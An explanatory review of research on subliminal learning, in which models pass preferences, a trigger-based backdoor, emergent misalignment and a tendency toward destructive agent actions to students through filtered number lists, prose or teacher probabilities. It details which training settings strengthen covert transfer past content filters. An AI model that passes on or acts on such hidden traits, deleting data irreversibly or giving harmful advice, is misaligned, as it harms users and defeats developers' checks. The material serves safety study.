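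Transfer between different base models appears under some training settings and not others, so averaging over all settings could hide it. The researchers trained ten teachers for most pairs of models and tried each with 30 to 56 student settings, which varied details such as the learning rate and the number of passes through the data. They also trained a control student for each setting.

They then counted "exceedances", students that give the teacher's animal a higher probability than *every* control student for the same pair of models. With 56 controls, a student that gained nothing from the teacher's preference would come top of the 57 comparable runs less than 2% of the time. Among pairs that differed in both initialization and data order, 5,010 of 26,879 students (19%) were exceedances. To estimate how many would occur by chance, the researchers randomly reassigned the label "control"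 among matched runs 20,000 times, and 95% of these reshufflings produced no more than 586 exceedances.

| Base models of teacher and student | Pythia: share of students beating every control | Pythia: median gain of those students (points) | OLMo: share of students beating every control | OLMo: median gain of those students (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 | 86% | 9.6 |
| Same initialization, different data | 47% | 6.0 | 37% | 2.1 |
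| Different initialization, same data | 16% | 1.9 | 48% | 3.4 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 | 37% | 2.5 |
| Different size (Pythia-160M and 410M) | 18% | 1.9 | – | – |
| Different architecture (Pythia and OLMo, pooled) | 14% | 2.5 | – | – |

"Different data" means the same text in a different order for Pythia and a different text collection for OLMo. The gains are in percentage points over the matched control.

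The medians cover only the students that beat every control. When the two Pythia models differ in both respects, this excludes four out of five students, so the typical student gained less than the median of 0.8 points.

The Pythia medians also mix four animals in different proportions. Dog, the animal that passed best, accounts for over half of the runs with a shared initialization but only a quarter of the runs where both differ. For dog alone, the median gain among exceedances is 49.0 points for the same model, 10.4 with a shared initialization and 5.6 when both differ. For pig, the median when both differ is only 0.4 points. An untuned Pythia-160M gives "dog" a probability of about 1%, so a gain of 5.6 points is large in relative terms. The largest gain between models that differed in both respects was 61.1 points.

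Where cross-model transfer was large enough to measure, Tang and colleagues checked whether training on another model's numbers had made the student more likely to name animals in general. In one comparison, the probability of "dog" in Pythia-160M rose by 4.2 points, while no other animal rose by more than 0.1. So the students acquired the teacher's particular preference.

### Does sharing only the initialization help?

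The gradient argument suggests that traits should transfer better between networks with the same random starting weights than between unrelated ones, since some resemblance might survive pretraining. Transfer was better in Pythia models with the same starting weights. Averaged over all matched runs for dog, including the failures, students gained 6.8 points more when they shared the teacher's initialization but not its data order than when they shared neither. Sharing only the data order gave no detectable advantage for dog.

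In OLMo, sharing the initialization made no detectable difference. The OLMo and Pythia tests aren't quite equivalent, because the OLMo models with a shared initialization were trained on entirely different text, while the Pythia models were trained on the same text in a different order. Training on different text may erase more of the networks' initial similarity. Whatever the reason, a common initialization is neither necessary for transfer nor reliably helpful.

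Having the same trained weights helps much more consistently. When the researchers changed only the student's base model, keeping the teachers and their numbers fixed, the student that shared the teacher's base did better at every stage of training in 70 of 72 Pythia comparisons and all 15 OLMo comparisons. In both exceptions, the teacher was a Pythia-160M retrained with a slightly different learning-rate schedule. Students built on that same model acquired the preference quickly and then lost most of it, while students built on two other versions of Pythia-160M kept gaining and overtook them.

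Cross-model transfer in Pythia was strongest after about 20 passes through the number lists, and it was still rising when training stopped. That much training on numbers damages a small model's language ability. In a separate experiment of the same length, where teacher and student shared a base model, average loss on ordinary text rose by 1 to 4 nats in the students that acquired the trait. The typical probability they gave to the correct next word therefore fell by a factor of roughly 3 to 55. Control students also deteriorated without acquiring the trait, so the damage doesn't explain the transfer. But no developer would want to use such a model, so the size of the Pythia effects may have little bearing on practical training.

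The OLMo results are better evidence in this respect because the same kind of training barely affected those models' language ability. Between 37% and 48% of OLMo students whose base differed from their teacher's still beat every control. Their median gains were only 2.1 to 3.4 percentage points, but the untuned OLMo models named the target animal, the elephant, with a probability of just 2.3% to 3.5%, so that probability roughly doubled.

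### Good teachers and good students

The one-step formula from the gradient argument multiplies a term for the student by a term for the teacher. If the teacher's trait is equally strong in both cases, swapping the two models doesn't change the product, so transfer from model A to model B should be as strong as transfer from B to A. Tang and colleagues found that transfer is often stronger in one direction, even between models of the same size and architecture. For example, three PolyPythia models passed the dog preference more strongly to Pythia-160M than to one another. Among the OLMo models, one pretrained on the C4 text collection was a comparatively strong teacher for both of its partners, while one pretrained on the Dolma collection was a comparatively strong student of both of its own.

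To see where this asymmetry comes from, the researchers took copies of a single model from 13 points in its pretraining and trained every copy on numbers from every other. Preferences transferred poorly between early copies, even though the teachers had learned them almost perfectly. Transfer rose sharply late in pretraining, but a copy's ability to pass on a preference didn't rise in step with its ability to acquire one. For example, Pythia-160M was a better teacher than student after 85,000 steps.

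A simple equation describes most of the results. If $M_{ts}$ is the gain when copy $t$ teaches copy $s$, then

$$M_{ts} \approx a_t\,b_s + c\,e^{-|t-s|/L}$$

where $a_t$ measures how well copy $t$ teaches, $b_s$ measures how well copy $s$ learns, and the last term is a bonus for copies that are close together in pretraining. This equation predicted 90% to 97% of the variation in pairs held out of the fit, across 13 sets of Pythia copies. It also worked well for three of four OLMo models.

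Suppose model A has a teaching score of 0.9 and a learning score of 0.2, while model B has 0.3 and 0.8. Ignoring the bonus for closeness, A teaching B gives a gain of 0.72, while B teaching A gives only 0.06. The gain is 0.18 when A teaches itself and 0.24 when B does. A researcher who tested only same-model pairs would conclude that both models were nearly immune, and would miss the strong transfer from A to B. The example is exaggerated, since the equation describes copies of one model and doesn't directly apply to unrelated models, but Tang and colleagues also conclude that weak transfer within a model doesn't rule out substantial transfer to another.

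Qwen2.5 learned poorly even from its own numbers, so the two models' different origins may not fully explain why GPT-4.1 nano's numbers failed to shift it in early experiments. Poor learning explains less well why Qwen2.5 didn't acquire the cat preference from OLMo-3's numbers, since it readily acquires that preference from its own.

### What the numbers carry

A student might be learning which numbers the teacher favours, or subtler patterns, such as which number tends to follow another. To separate these possibilities, Tang and colleagues built artificial lists. They counted how often each number came first in the biased teacher's completions. Then they took lists written by the untuned model and replaced every number in the completions with a random draw from those counts. The new lists kept the teacher's favourite numbers but none of its other patterns, because each number was drawn independently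 of the prompt and of its neighbours.

They measured how much of the transfer survived as

$$\frac{p_{\text{artificial}} - p_{\text{control}}}{p_{\text{real}} - p_{\text{control}}}$$

where each $p$ is the student's probability for the animal after training on that kind of list. For dog in Pythia-160M, the three probabilities were 0.459 for artificial lists, 0.730 for real ones and 0.011 for the control, so 62% of the transfer survived. Over four animals and three versions of Pythia-160M, the figure ranged from 40% to 92%. For the elephant preference in four OLMo models, it was only 5% to 36%.

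Transfer depends on the particular numbers used. When the researchers kept the same set of probabilities but assigned them to different numbers of the same length, transfer fell to near the control level in five of six tests.

The high Pythia figures need a caveat because the teachers wrote very short completions. Fine-tuning had taught them to stop after one word, and at the end of pretraining they averaged barely more than one number per list. The real lists therefore had almost no sequence for the artificial version to destroy, and the artificial lists gave the student about ten times as many numbers. When the lists were cut to a single number, only 29% of the dog transfer survived in the final Pythia-160M. Frequencies alone can carry a preference, but the 40% to 92% range probably overstates their share of the signal.

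Whether a student that copies those frequencies also comes to favour dogs depends on its own links between numbers and animals. Long and Paulo studied these links without a teacher, by training Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta, on 19,990 lists of uniformly random numbers. For each number, they estimated how much training on it would push the model towards naming a chosen animal. The estimate is a dot product of two gradients, much like the student's term in the one-step formula. They then retrained the original model on the same lists while ignoring some of the numbers.

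Before any training, the model named the elephant in 17% of its answers. The rate rose to 80% when the model ignored the 27% of numbers that pushed hardest against elephants, and fell to almost zero when it ignored the 27% that pushed hardest towards them. Ignoring numbers at random left the rate roughly unchanged. The effect extended beyond a few numbers. When the researchers ranked the numbers by how they pushed the answer and had the model ignore one tenth of the ranking at a time, the elephant rate moved steadily from 1% to 50%, depending on which tenth it ignored.

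The most effective numbers vary even with the seed and data order, so it makes sense that cross-model transfer through numbers is usually weak. If two networks' associations overlap a little, some transfer should still occur, as it did between the Pythia and OLMo models. Any study that used the mislabelled PolyPythia weight-seed models would understate the effect of initialization. Paulo co-wrote both papers and retrained the replacement models, so an accidental mix-up is unlikely here.

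The association can shift even within one model. When Long and Paulo ranked the numbers with the original Llama model, instead of a copy that had already trained on the random lists, ignoring the anti-elephant numbers raised the elephant rate to only about 25% to 28%. This could partly be because predictions from the starting weights are less accurate by the end of training. Long and Paulo describe their results as preliminary and are unsure why the method works.

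### When the student sees the teacher's probabilities

All the experiments so far gave the student text that the teacher had written. Developers also use on-policy distillation, where the student writes the text and the teacher supplies its probabilities for every possible next token. This is much more information than a sampled number. Tang and colleagues made teachers for this test by fine-tuning models on about 8,000 artificial documents that mention in passing that bears are the best-loved animal. Each student continued snippets of ordinary text, and the researchers discarded any continuation that mentioned an animal. At each remaining position the student trained to reduce

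$$\sum_v p_S(v)\,\log\frac{p_S(v)}{p_T(v)}$$

where $p_S(v)$ and $p_T(v)$ are the probabilities that student and teacher give to the token $v$. The sum is zero when the two agree completely and positive otherwise. Control students trained in the same way with a teacher whose documents had mentioned no animals.

With this method, students that shared the teacher's base model no longer had a consistent advantage in small Pythia models. The researchers tested all 100 teacher-student pairings among ten versions of Pythia-160M, for both bear and lion preferences. Every student preferred the animal more strongly than its control did.

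The preference also passed between models of different sizes and families, including from Pythia to another OLMo model and between Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. It passed in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, counting only average gains of at least two points. All four failures had Pythia-160M as the student and a teacher of a billion weights or more. As a teacher, Pythia-160M passed its preference to every larger Pythia model up to 2.8 billion weights. In 13 of the 30 pairs, the student acquired a stronger preference from an unrelated teacher than from a teacher built on its own base.

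These results are weaker evidence against the original condition than they look. The student's text contained no bears, but the teacher's probabilities included one for the word "bear" at every position, and that word means the same thing in every model. The researchers tested this by limiting the loss to the teacher's ten most likely tokens at each position, then removing 43 animal-name tokens from the loss. Transfer from Pythia-160M to a copy of itself dropped sharply but stayed above the control, while transfer to Pythia-410M almost vanished.

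In the cross-model pair tested this way, animal names carried nearly all of the signal. The same is probably true of many of the other pairs. If subliminal learning requires that the teacher's outputs have no meaningful connection to the trait, this transfer mostly does not count. The transfer is still a practical problem, because a developer who checked only the training text would find no sign of the preference.

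Under this method too, models can teach before they can learn. Tang and colleagues compared copies of small models from early and late in pretraining, in 33 sets. In every set, a teacher from step 2,000 passed the preference to later students, but later teachers with stronger preferences passed almost nothing to a student from step 2,000. This kind of difference in development may explain part of the asymmetry between models, though the researchers offer this only as a possibility.

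### From Qwen to Llama

Pythia-160M is very small by current standards, and neither it nor the OLMo-1B models were trained as chat assistants. Tang and colleagues also tested mostly animal preferences, with a smaller study of trees and colours. There is much less evidence on whether number lists can carry a trait between unrelated models of a more useful size.

Feng and colleagues ran the most direct test. They prompted Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to love cats and had it write a million number sequences, a hundred times as many as most studies use. They then trained one student from a fresh copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and another from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, both on these sequences. The Qwen student named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers, depending on the LoRA setting. The Llama student named them in a few percent, compared with none of 1,000 answers before training.

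The researchers trained each of these students with only one random seed, but the gap appeared again with 200,000 sequences and two seeds per student. The evidence that Llama acquired anything is weaker, because the reported baseline is the untrained Llama, and training on a million number lists could change a model's favourite animal for reasons unrelated to the teacher. Training a Llama student on numbers from a Qwen model with no cat prompt would settle this. However, Llama-3 models show little subliminal learning even from their own numbers under the standard method, so another student model might acquire more.

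Feng and colleagues report that Simon Schrodi and colleagues found some transfer through numbers between Qwen and Google's Gemma models, which Tang and colleagues describe as a few modest cases. Preferences seem to pass between model families more easily through ordinary prose. *Subliminal Learning Across Models* reports using prose to pass on positive sentiment towards targets such as the UK and Ronald Reagan. For number lists, the evidence suggests that a different base model usually reduces transfer to a small fraction of its same-model strength but doesn't reliably prevent it. Developers therefore can't rely on a different base model to block hidden traits, particularly when training on far more data than the original experiments used.

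## How reliable is the effect when the base model is shared?

A shared base model doesn't guarantee transfer. Two groups can run apparently identical number experiments on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and one gets a student that prefers cats while the other finds no effect. In 2026 researchers disagreed about whether the effect requires LoRA, whether it requires a particular kind of optimizer, and which models show it. Most of the disagreement comes from training settings, mainly the learning rate (which controls how far each step moves the weights) and the amount of data.

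### LoRA rank

Nief and colleagues trained Qwen students at LoRA ranks from 1 to 512, and with full fine-tuning. Transfer rose and then fell as the rank grew. Students of a teacher that preferred cats named the cat in 10.7% of answers at rank 2, 39.0% at rank 8 and 1.4% at rank 128, compared with 9.5% for the untrained model. The owl preference peaked at rank 64, and the dolphin preference didn't transfer at any rank. Nothing transferred with full fine-tuning. Nief and colleagues concluded that subliminal learning is an artifact of LoRA. If so, developers who update all of a model's weights would have little risk of passing on hidden traits this way.

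But Nief and colleagues used the same learning rate, 0.0002, at every rank, which puts low ranks at a disadvantage. They set $\alpha = r$, so the scaling factor in LoRA's update $\frac{\alpha}{r}BA$ is always 1. Their optimizer moves every entry of $A$ and $B$ by roughly the learning rate at each step, whatever the rank. Each entry of $BA$ is a sum of $r$ products, so at the same learning rate a rank-1 adapter changes the model much less than a rank-256 adapter does.

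Feng and colleagues reproduced the inverted U, with transfer rising and then falling as rank increased, when all ranks shared a learning rate. After they tuned the rate separately for each rank, transfer was strongest at rank 1 and fell steadily up to rank 256 for cat, owl, dog and even dolphin. A rank-1 student trained on 25,800 number lists named the cat in 87% of answers, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student.

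Feng and colleagues picked the learning rate that produced the most transfer, excluding students whose text had become incoherent, so their results show what is possible, which may differ from what a developer would get. A developer would more likely pick the rate with the lowest held-out loss (error on examples the student hasn't trained on). Under that rule, the cat and dolphin preferences still passed best at low ranks, but owl and dog passed only weakly at any rank, because the selected rates were too low for those preferences to transfer.

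Whether a preference transfers under full fine-tuning depends on the amount of data. With 10,000 lists, only students trained at the lowest ranks acquired the cat preference strongly, and those at ranks of 32 and above barely did. With 500,000 lists, students at every rank Feng and colleagues tried acquired it, and so did a fully fine-tuned student. The dog preference needed a million lists to transfer under full fine-tuning. An earlier forum post by Lawrence Feng, *Subliminal learning happens at every rank*, had identified the learning rate and the amount of data as the deciding factors. Nief and colleagues were right that full fine-tuning on 10,000 lists from a prompted teacher transfers almost nothing, but calling the effect an "artifact" is too strong, because low-rank training seems to make it appear with much less data.

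Changing the teacher can also make up for a small dataset. In *Subliminal Steering*, Morgulis and Hewitt replaced the teacher's system prompt with a steering vector, and fully fine-tuned students acquired preferences from only 10,000 lists. They steered the teachers as hard as they could without spoiling the lists, so those lists probably carried a stronger signal than a prompted teacher's. Feng and colleagues repeated the experiment for three animals, with one seed each, and found that transfer hardly varied between ranks 1 and 256. Transfer was weaker with full fine-tuning for owl and cat, and about as strong for dog.

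### Why restricting the student strengthens transfer

Regularization is anything in training that limits how freely a model can fit its examples. Feng and colleagues found that it strengthened subliminal learning, although developers use it partly to stop fine-tuning from changing a model in unintended ways. A low LoRA rank is one form of regularization, and the researchers tested whether other forms had the same effect.

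They first tried penalties on the size of the adapter's entries. After each optimizer step, an L2 penalty shrinks every entry $\theta$ slightly,

$$\theta \leftarrow (1-\eta\lambda)\,\theta$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. An L1 penalty instead moves each entry towards zero by a fixed amount and sets the smallest to exactly zero. With 10,000 lists and no penalty, a rank-128 student never named the cat. With an L2 penalty it named the cat in 78% of answers, and with an L1 penalty in 80%. A rank-8 student without a penalty reached 62%.

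Training on more distinct lists also strengthened transfer, while repeating the same lists helped much less. Students trained on 10,000 lists for 40 passes could reproduce them within a few passes. Their preference for cats kept rising slowly, but at the higher ranks it stayed below that of students trained on 25,800 lists for two passes.

Feng and colleagues explain all of this in terms of simplicity. A student can fit the teacher's numbers by memorising individual lists or by making one general change that reproduces the teacher's habits everywhere. Memorising takes more capacity with each new list, though not when old lists are repeated, while a general change takes the same capacity however many lists there are. If making the model love cats is a simple change, anything that discourages memorising should push the student towards that change.

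The structure of the students' updates partly supports this. In a rank-256 student trained with an L2 penalty, the strongest direction in each weight matrix held 83% of the update (measured by squared size). With only that direction kept, the student answered "cat" 82% of the time, compared with 79% with the whole update. This fits the finding that a single steering vector carries most of the trait. But a fully fine-tuned student that had learned to love owls from a million lists spread its update over almost 2,000 directions, and with only the strongest kept, it answered "owl" just 2% of the time. So a simple update makes transfer easier but isn't necessary for it.

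The explanation also predicts that complicated traits should need a higher rank. Feng and colleagues tested this using a backdoor from work by Jan Dubiński and colleagues. A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger, and here the teacher answered in French whenever a question contained a female name. Students trained on the teacher's probabilities for number lists acquired the backdoor most strongly at ranks 3 to 8, less strongly at ranks 1 and 2, and not at all under full fine-tuning. Reproducing the full behaviour took about three directions of the teacher's own update. These results fit the explanation, but the only teacher tested had a rank-8 adapter, so the best rank for the student might depend on the teacher's adapter and not on the trait.

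### The optimizer

Blank and colleagues found that Qwen students acquired the cat preference with Adam but not with plain gradient descent. Plain gradient descent multiplies every weight's gradient by the same learning rate. Adaptive optimizers such as Adam also divide each weight's step by a running estimate of how large that weight's gradients usually are, so all weights move by similar amounts.

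Blank and colleagues trace the difference between Adam and plain gradient descent to a small fraction of the adapter's weights with unusually large gradients. In plain gradient descent, these gradients drown out the weak component along the teacher's steering vector. When the researchers froze the tenth of the weights with the largest gradients and gave all the others the same scale, the students acquired the preference without any adaptive scaling during training. To check whether plain gradient descent had failed only because it fitted the data less well, they raised its learning rate until its final training loss matched Adam's, but the students still did not acquire the preference.

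Other groups got plain gradient descent to work. Nief and colleagues found it about as effective as their adaptive optimizer on Qwen, and Morgulis and Hewitt succeeded with steered teachers after searching for good settings. Tang and colleagues found that, with LoRA, plain gradient descent passed on the dog and lion preferences in Pythia-160M at least as strongly as AdamW, a common variant of Adam, but only at a learning rate several hundred times higher. With full fine-tuning on 10,000 lists, only plain gradient descent worked. AdamW failed at all eight learning rates tested, although some of them damaged the students' general language ability as much as plain gradient descent did.

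Learning rate and amount of data together explain much of the disagreement. Feng and colleagues trained rank-8 students for 4,500 steps with plain gradient descent at a learning rate of 3, which is 15,000 times the rate they used for AdamW. These students acquired the cat preference from 100,000 different lists but not from 10,000 lists repeated 30 times. Students trained with AdamW acquired it even from the repeated lists. A researcher who switched to plain gradient descent with 10,000 lists could easily find no effect and conclude that plain gradient descent can't work. Matching the training loss wouldn't reveal the problem, because a student can also lower that loss by memorising the lists.

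Nief and colleagues obtained transfer with plain gradient descent and only 10,000 lists, but Blank and colleagues report that they tried the same settings without success. The particular lists might explain the difference, because Nief and colleagues found that most of the variation between their runs came from the random seed used to write the lists, and little from the seed used to train the student. An adaptive optimizer clearly makes transfer easier to obtain, but it isn't necessary, since transfer has occurred without one.

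### The system prompt

In most of these experiments, every training example begins with the same system prompt. For Qwen2.5, this is the default prompt, which introduces the model as Qwen, a helpful assistant from Alibaba Cloud. Nief and colleagues varied the prompt both when training the student on the wolf-loving teacher's numbers and when asking it about animals. The table gives the percentage of answers that mentioned wolves at rank 32. The untrained model's rate was 8.9%.

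| System prompt in training | Tested with Qwen's default prompt | Tested with no system prompt | Tested with a ChatGPT prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen's default prompt | 50.4 | 12.9 | 19.9 |
| No system prompt | 2.3 | 16.0 | 18.8 |
| ChatGPT prompt ("You are ChatGPT, created by OpenAI…") | 0.7 | 13.0 | 95.7 |

A student trained with the default prompt mentioned wolves in half of its answers when the prompt was present and in 12.9% when it was missing. The student trained with the ChatGPT prompt mentioned wolves at almost the same rate as the latter when tested with no prompt. The 12.9% may therefore be how often Qwen mentions wolves without a prompt, and probably isn't left over from the teacher's preference.

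The prompt that works best for one animal can work poorly for another. The ChatGPT prompt gave the strongest wolf preference in the table, but when the trait was a preference for cats, students trained and tested with it named the cat in at most 1.3% of answers. Changing "Qwen" to "Claude" in the default prompt raised the wolf rate at rank 32 from 50.4% to 74.4%, and cut the cat rate at rank 8 from 39.0% to 0.7%. Nief and colleagues have no explanation for which combinations work.

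The researchers found where in the text the trait takes effect by switching the LoRA update on at some tokens and off at others while the student was answering. Switching it on only at the word "Qwen" in the system prompt recovered most of the cat and eagle preferences, while switching it on everywhere except that word left little of either. They narrowed the location to the feedforward layers, which process each token separately, in the first half of the network. This probably happens because the prompt is identical in every training example, so training can attach the teacher's influence to it, and attention then carries that influence to later tokens.

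A student can also acquire a preference with an empty system prompt. In that case, the update acts at the chat template's markers, the tokens that separate the user's turn from the assistant's. Removing the template from both training and testing removed the effect.

Small base models, by contrast, can acquire preferences without a fixed prompt. Pythia-160M has no system prompt or chat template, and Tang and colleagues' students acquired preferences from lists that followed varied openings such as "Here is a number sequence:". These students often trained for many more passes over the data, and their teachers were fine-tuned, so several differences could explain why they needed no fixed prompt.

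### Which animals and which models

According to Zur and colleagues, the original Qwen experiments failed to pass on preferences for several animals, including bulls, dogs and lions. Feng and colleagues have since shown that several of the failures came from the settings. The dog preference passes well at rank 1, and so does a preference for kangaroos, which had also failed originally. Preferences for frogs and rabbits passed strongly too, although they trained only one student for each.

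The frog and rabbit results weaken the case for steerability as a firm test of which traits can pass. In experiments by Blank and colleagues, both animals were among the four that failed under steering and under subliminal learning. Since both preferences can pass at rank 1, the test may identify traits that are hard, rather than impossible, to transfer. The kangaroo, frog and rabbit preferences needed higher learning rates than cat or dog and passed only within a narrow range of rates. The leopard preference still has not passed, and two further students at rank 1 stayed close to the untrained model.

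Reports on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct conflict more directly. Nief and colleagues found almost no transfer for cat, eagle or wolf at any rank. Blank and colleagues found that LoRA training with Adam raised the preference above the untrained model's in three models, including this one. An appendix to their paper lists which animal preferences transferred in Llama and which didn't. A different appendix describes a Llama student that acquired a preference for tigers from a teacher's paraphrases of ordinary text.

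The two groups probably measured different things. Blank and colleagues tested 16 animals, while Nief and colleagues tested only three, which may be among those that transfer poorly in Llama. Nief and colleagues also kept the learning rate they had used for Qwen. Feng and colleagues showed that an untuned learning rate can give misleading results, but they tuned the number experiment on Qwen. A similar search for the best learning rate on Llama would do much to settle the question.

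Morgulis and Hewitt give another reason to doubt that some models are immune. They tested nine animals in four models. With prompted teachers, preferences passed to the students only in Qwen2.5-7B, and not in DeepSeek-7B-Chat, Llama-3.2-3B or Microsoft's small Phi-3 model. With steered teachers, they passed in all four. The students in all four models could therefore learn a preference from numbers, and the prompted teachers' number lists may have carried too little of it.

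Results vary even when the model and the animal stay the same. Qwen students in the experiments by Blank and colleagues named the cat in 67.7% of answers on average, but with only six seeds, the 95% confidence interval ran from 49.0% to 86.4%. A single failed run is therefore weak evidence that a trait can't pass, and measuring how strongly it usually passes takes several runs.

### From the laboratory to a large training run

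The forum post *Measuring subliminal trait transfer with confusion matrices* (2026) describes the effect as very brittle, since any one of many variables can remove it, and adds that researchers can't yet reliably predict which traits a training run will pass on. This brittleness can't be relied on as protection, because large training runs differ from laboratory experiments in some ways that make transfer more likely and others that make it less likely.

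Large developers often update all of a model's weights, which weakens transfer, but they also train on far more than 10,000 examples, which strengthens it. The closest comparison is Feng and colleagues' runs with 500,000 to a million lists, in which full fine-tuning did pass on the preference. But those datasets contained only one teacher's numbers, while a real training set mixes many sources. Feng and colleagues tested mixing in a related experiment, where a teacher that favoured Ronald Reagan answered ordinary instructions. Adding answers from an unbiased model weakened transfer at every rank, and small shares of biased answers had no visible effect. This is reassuring about small amounts of contaminated data, but less so when a company's own earlier model writes most of the training set, because all of those outputs come from a teacher with the same trait.

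Smaller companies that customise an existing model may be closer to the laboratory conditions. Nief and colleagues point out that commercial fine-tuning services commonly use LoRA. A customer might train a low-rank adapter on a few thousand synthetic examples, all with the same system prompt, and researchers find the effect most easily in these settings.

A developer should test a new model with the prompts it was trained on as well as with others. The wolf student showed nothing unusual without a system prompt, but it mentioned wolves in half of its answers with the default one. In a large run with many different system prompts, a trait has no single prompt to become tied to. The chat template's markers still appear in every conversation, though, and the experiments with an empty prompt suggest that a trait can become tied to those markers alone.

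## Does misalignment pass in the same way as a preference for an animal?

Misalignment passes from a teacher to a student that shares its base model, usually in a weaker form. But the independent evidence comes mostly from experiments that trained the student on ordinary prose or on the teacher's probabilities. Few groups have repeated the most alarming version of the original experiment, in which harmful behaviour passed through lists of numbers.

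### How the original study made a harmful teacher

Cloud and colleagues made their misaligned teachers by fine-tuning models on insecure code, which contains security holes that the model does not disclose. This narrow training can make a model harmful in conversations unrelated to programming, an effect called emergent misalignment. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, list support for AI dominance, extremist politics and misogyny among its effects.

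The misaligned teachers wrote number lists and step-by-step solutions to maths problems. In their tests of preferences, Cloud and colleagues also used computer code. They removed numbers with well-known negative associations, such as 666 and 911, from the misaligned teachers' lists. Vir and Bhatnagar (2025), in *Subliminal Corruption*, did the same and also banned 13, 69, 187 and 420. According to Brodsky, the written solutions that reached the student looked correct in content and format.

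Students of misaligned teachers gave harmful answers to open-ended questions, while students of aligned teachers did not. *A new study just upended AI safety*, a 2025 news story, describes a student that recommended selling drugs to someone who wanted to make money quickly, and reports that such answers were ten times as common as in the control group. We can't tell from that ratio how often students gave harmful answers, because such answers could be rare in both groups.

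The filtering is more convincing for numbers than for written solutions. A list of integers has little room for a hidden message that any reader could understand, and GPT-4.1 nano's numbers did not shift Qwen2.5, which supports this. But a worked solution is prose, and a filter that checks content and format could miss a slightly careless tone.

Repeating the experiment on open models is difficult because training on insecure code often fails to produce a harmful teacher. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that this training made GPT-4o worse on all six evaluations, but made only two of 12 open models consistently misaligned. Those two are DeepSeek-V3.1, with 671 billion weights, and Qwen3-235B, with 235 billion, and both are far larger than most academic groups can afford to fine-tune repeatedly.

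### Misalignment through ordinary answers

Askin and colleagues avoided this problem by training teachers directly on bad answers. Each teacher trained on 4,100 bad answers from one subject (medicine, finance or sport) and one task (giving advice, tutoring, critiquing or summarising). The student started from the same aligned model as the teacher and trained on up to five of the teacher's answers to each of 240 ordinary prompts.

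A judge model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, scored every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. The researchers kept only answers that scored at least 60 on both. When they tested the student, they counted an answer as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers, averaged over all 12 teachers and all 12 combinations of subject and task.

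| Model | Teacher | Student trained on the teacher's text | Student trained on the teacher's full probabilities | Student trained on its own text, scored by the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 49.8 | 27.1 | 39.7 | 38.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 52.1 | 29.8 | 39.9 | 41.2 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | 46.5 | 26.3 | 36.0 | 36.5 |

The last column covers on-policy distillation. Askin and colleagues compare the two models' probabilities only for the tokens the student wrote, while Tang and colleagues compare them for the whole vocabulary. The two losses are equal at each position when averaged over many samples, so it is not surprising that traits pass with both methods.

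Deleting the student's bad answers before each update did not reduce its misalignment. The researchers discarded 15–20% of the student's texts this way, and the Llama student still gave misaligned answers 39.6% of the time, compared with 39.3% without the filter. The student was therefore not simply learning to repeat its own occasional bad answers.

The signal in these experiments probably does have something to do with harm, though. Suppose the student writes "see a doctor", giving "doctor" a probability of 0.6 where the teacher gives it 0.2. That word adds the logarithm of the ratio, $\log 3 \approx 1.1$, to the loss, and training makes the student less likely to recommend a doctor. The text is harmless, but the correction reflects the teacher's bad judgement, and any model could learn from it. The text-only students have a milder version of the problem, because an answer that scores 65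 for alignment can still contain fairly poor advice.

Maths problems are a better test because their solutions leave little room for bad advice. Four Llama teachers gave misaligned answers 83.3% of the time. Students trained on the teachers' maths solutions did so 25.6% of the time, compared with 57.6% for students trained on ordinary answers and 6.7% for the untrained model. The maths students gave fewer misaligned answers than the other students despite having more than six times as many examples, so the content of the data clearly matters. But their rate was still almost four times the untrained model's.

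The comparison with the untrained model is imperfect, because fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's safety training by itself. Training a student on the original model's maths solutions would measure that effect. Another experiment by Askin and colleagues suggests that this effect isn't the whole explanation. When they trained misaligned students with an aligned teacher on the 240 ordinary prompts, misaligned answers fell from 75.3% to 0.4% in Llama and from 70.1% to 0.6% in Qwen3-14B. This worked almost as well when the aligned teacher scored the same answers that had made the students harmful.

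Askin and colleagues conclude that the kinds of misalignment a student acquires depend on the teacher, while the amount depends on the data. When a teacher misaligned on medical tutoring supplied the probabilities for text written by a model misaligned on sports summaries, the student's pattern of bad answers matched the teacher's. Transfer hardly fell when models from other families wrote the text. This does not test the shared-base condition, because the teacher still shared a base with the student.

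### Agents that delete files and cheat at chess

Misaligned actions matter more than misaligned advice, and two groups have tested agents, which are models that act through tools. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) trained a Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct teacher on 150 tasks where deleting something was the right response. The teacher then wrote 400 plans for safe tasks, such as generating reports. The researchers removed any plan that named a destructive tool or contained a word such as "remove" or "purge", and trained a student on the rest.

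The student then faced ambiguous tasks, such as handling an account that had broken the terms of service. It chose a destructive action first in 35.5% of trials, compared with 1.2% for the untrained model. The teacher's preference for deletion does not explain the whole rise, because the rate also rose in control students. It reached 6.9% when the teacher had trained on the same 150 tasks with reversible actions, and 16.4% when the teacher had trained on random harmless tasks. Dang and colleagues think that the short, direct plans teach a student to act without investigating first.

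In a second environment, the agents could look things up before acting, and their actions took effect. The student destroyed something irreversibly in 33.9% of episodes, compared with 11.2% for the student of the reversible teacher and 6.4% for the untrained model. This is fairly good evidence of real transfer, but the rates for the three students in the first test ranged from 8.8% to 59.8%.

The filter may have passed on some of the trait. It removed 39% to 84% of the biased teacher's plans and almost none of the control teachers', so the remaining tasks were an unusual selection. With Qwen2.5 models of 14 and 32 billion weights, the filter kept most of the plans and students still acquired the tendency, so it can pass without heavy selection.

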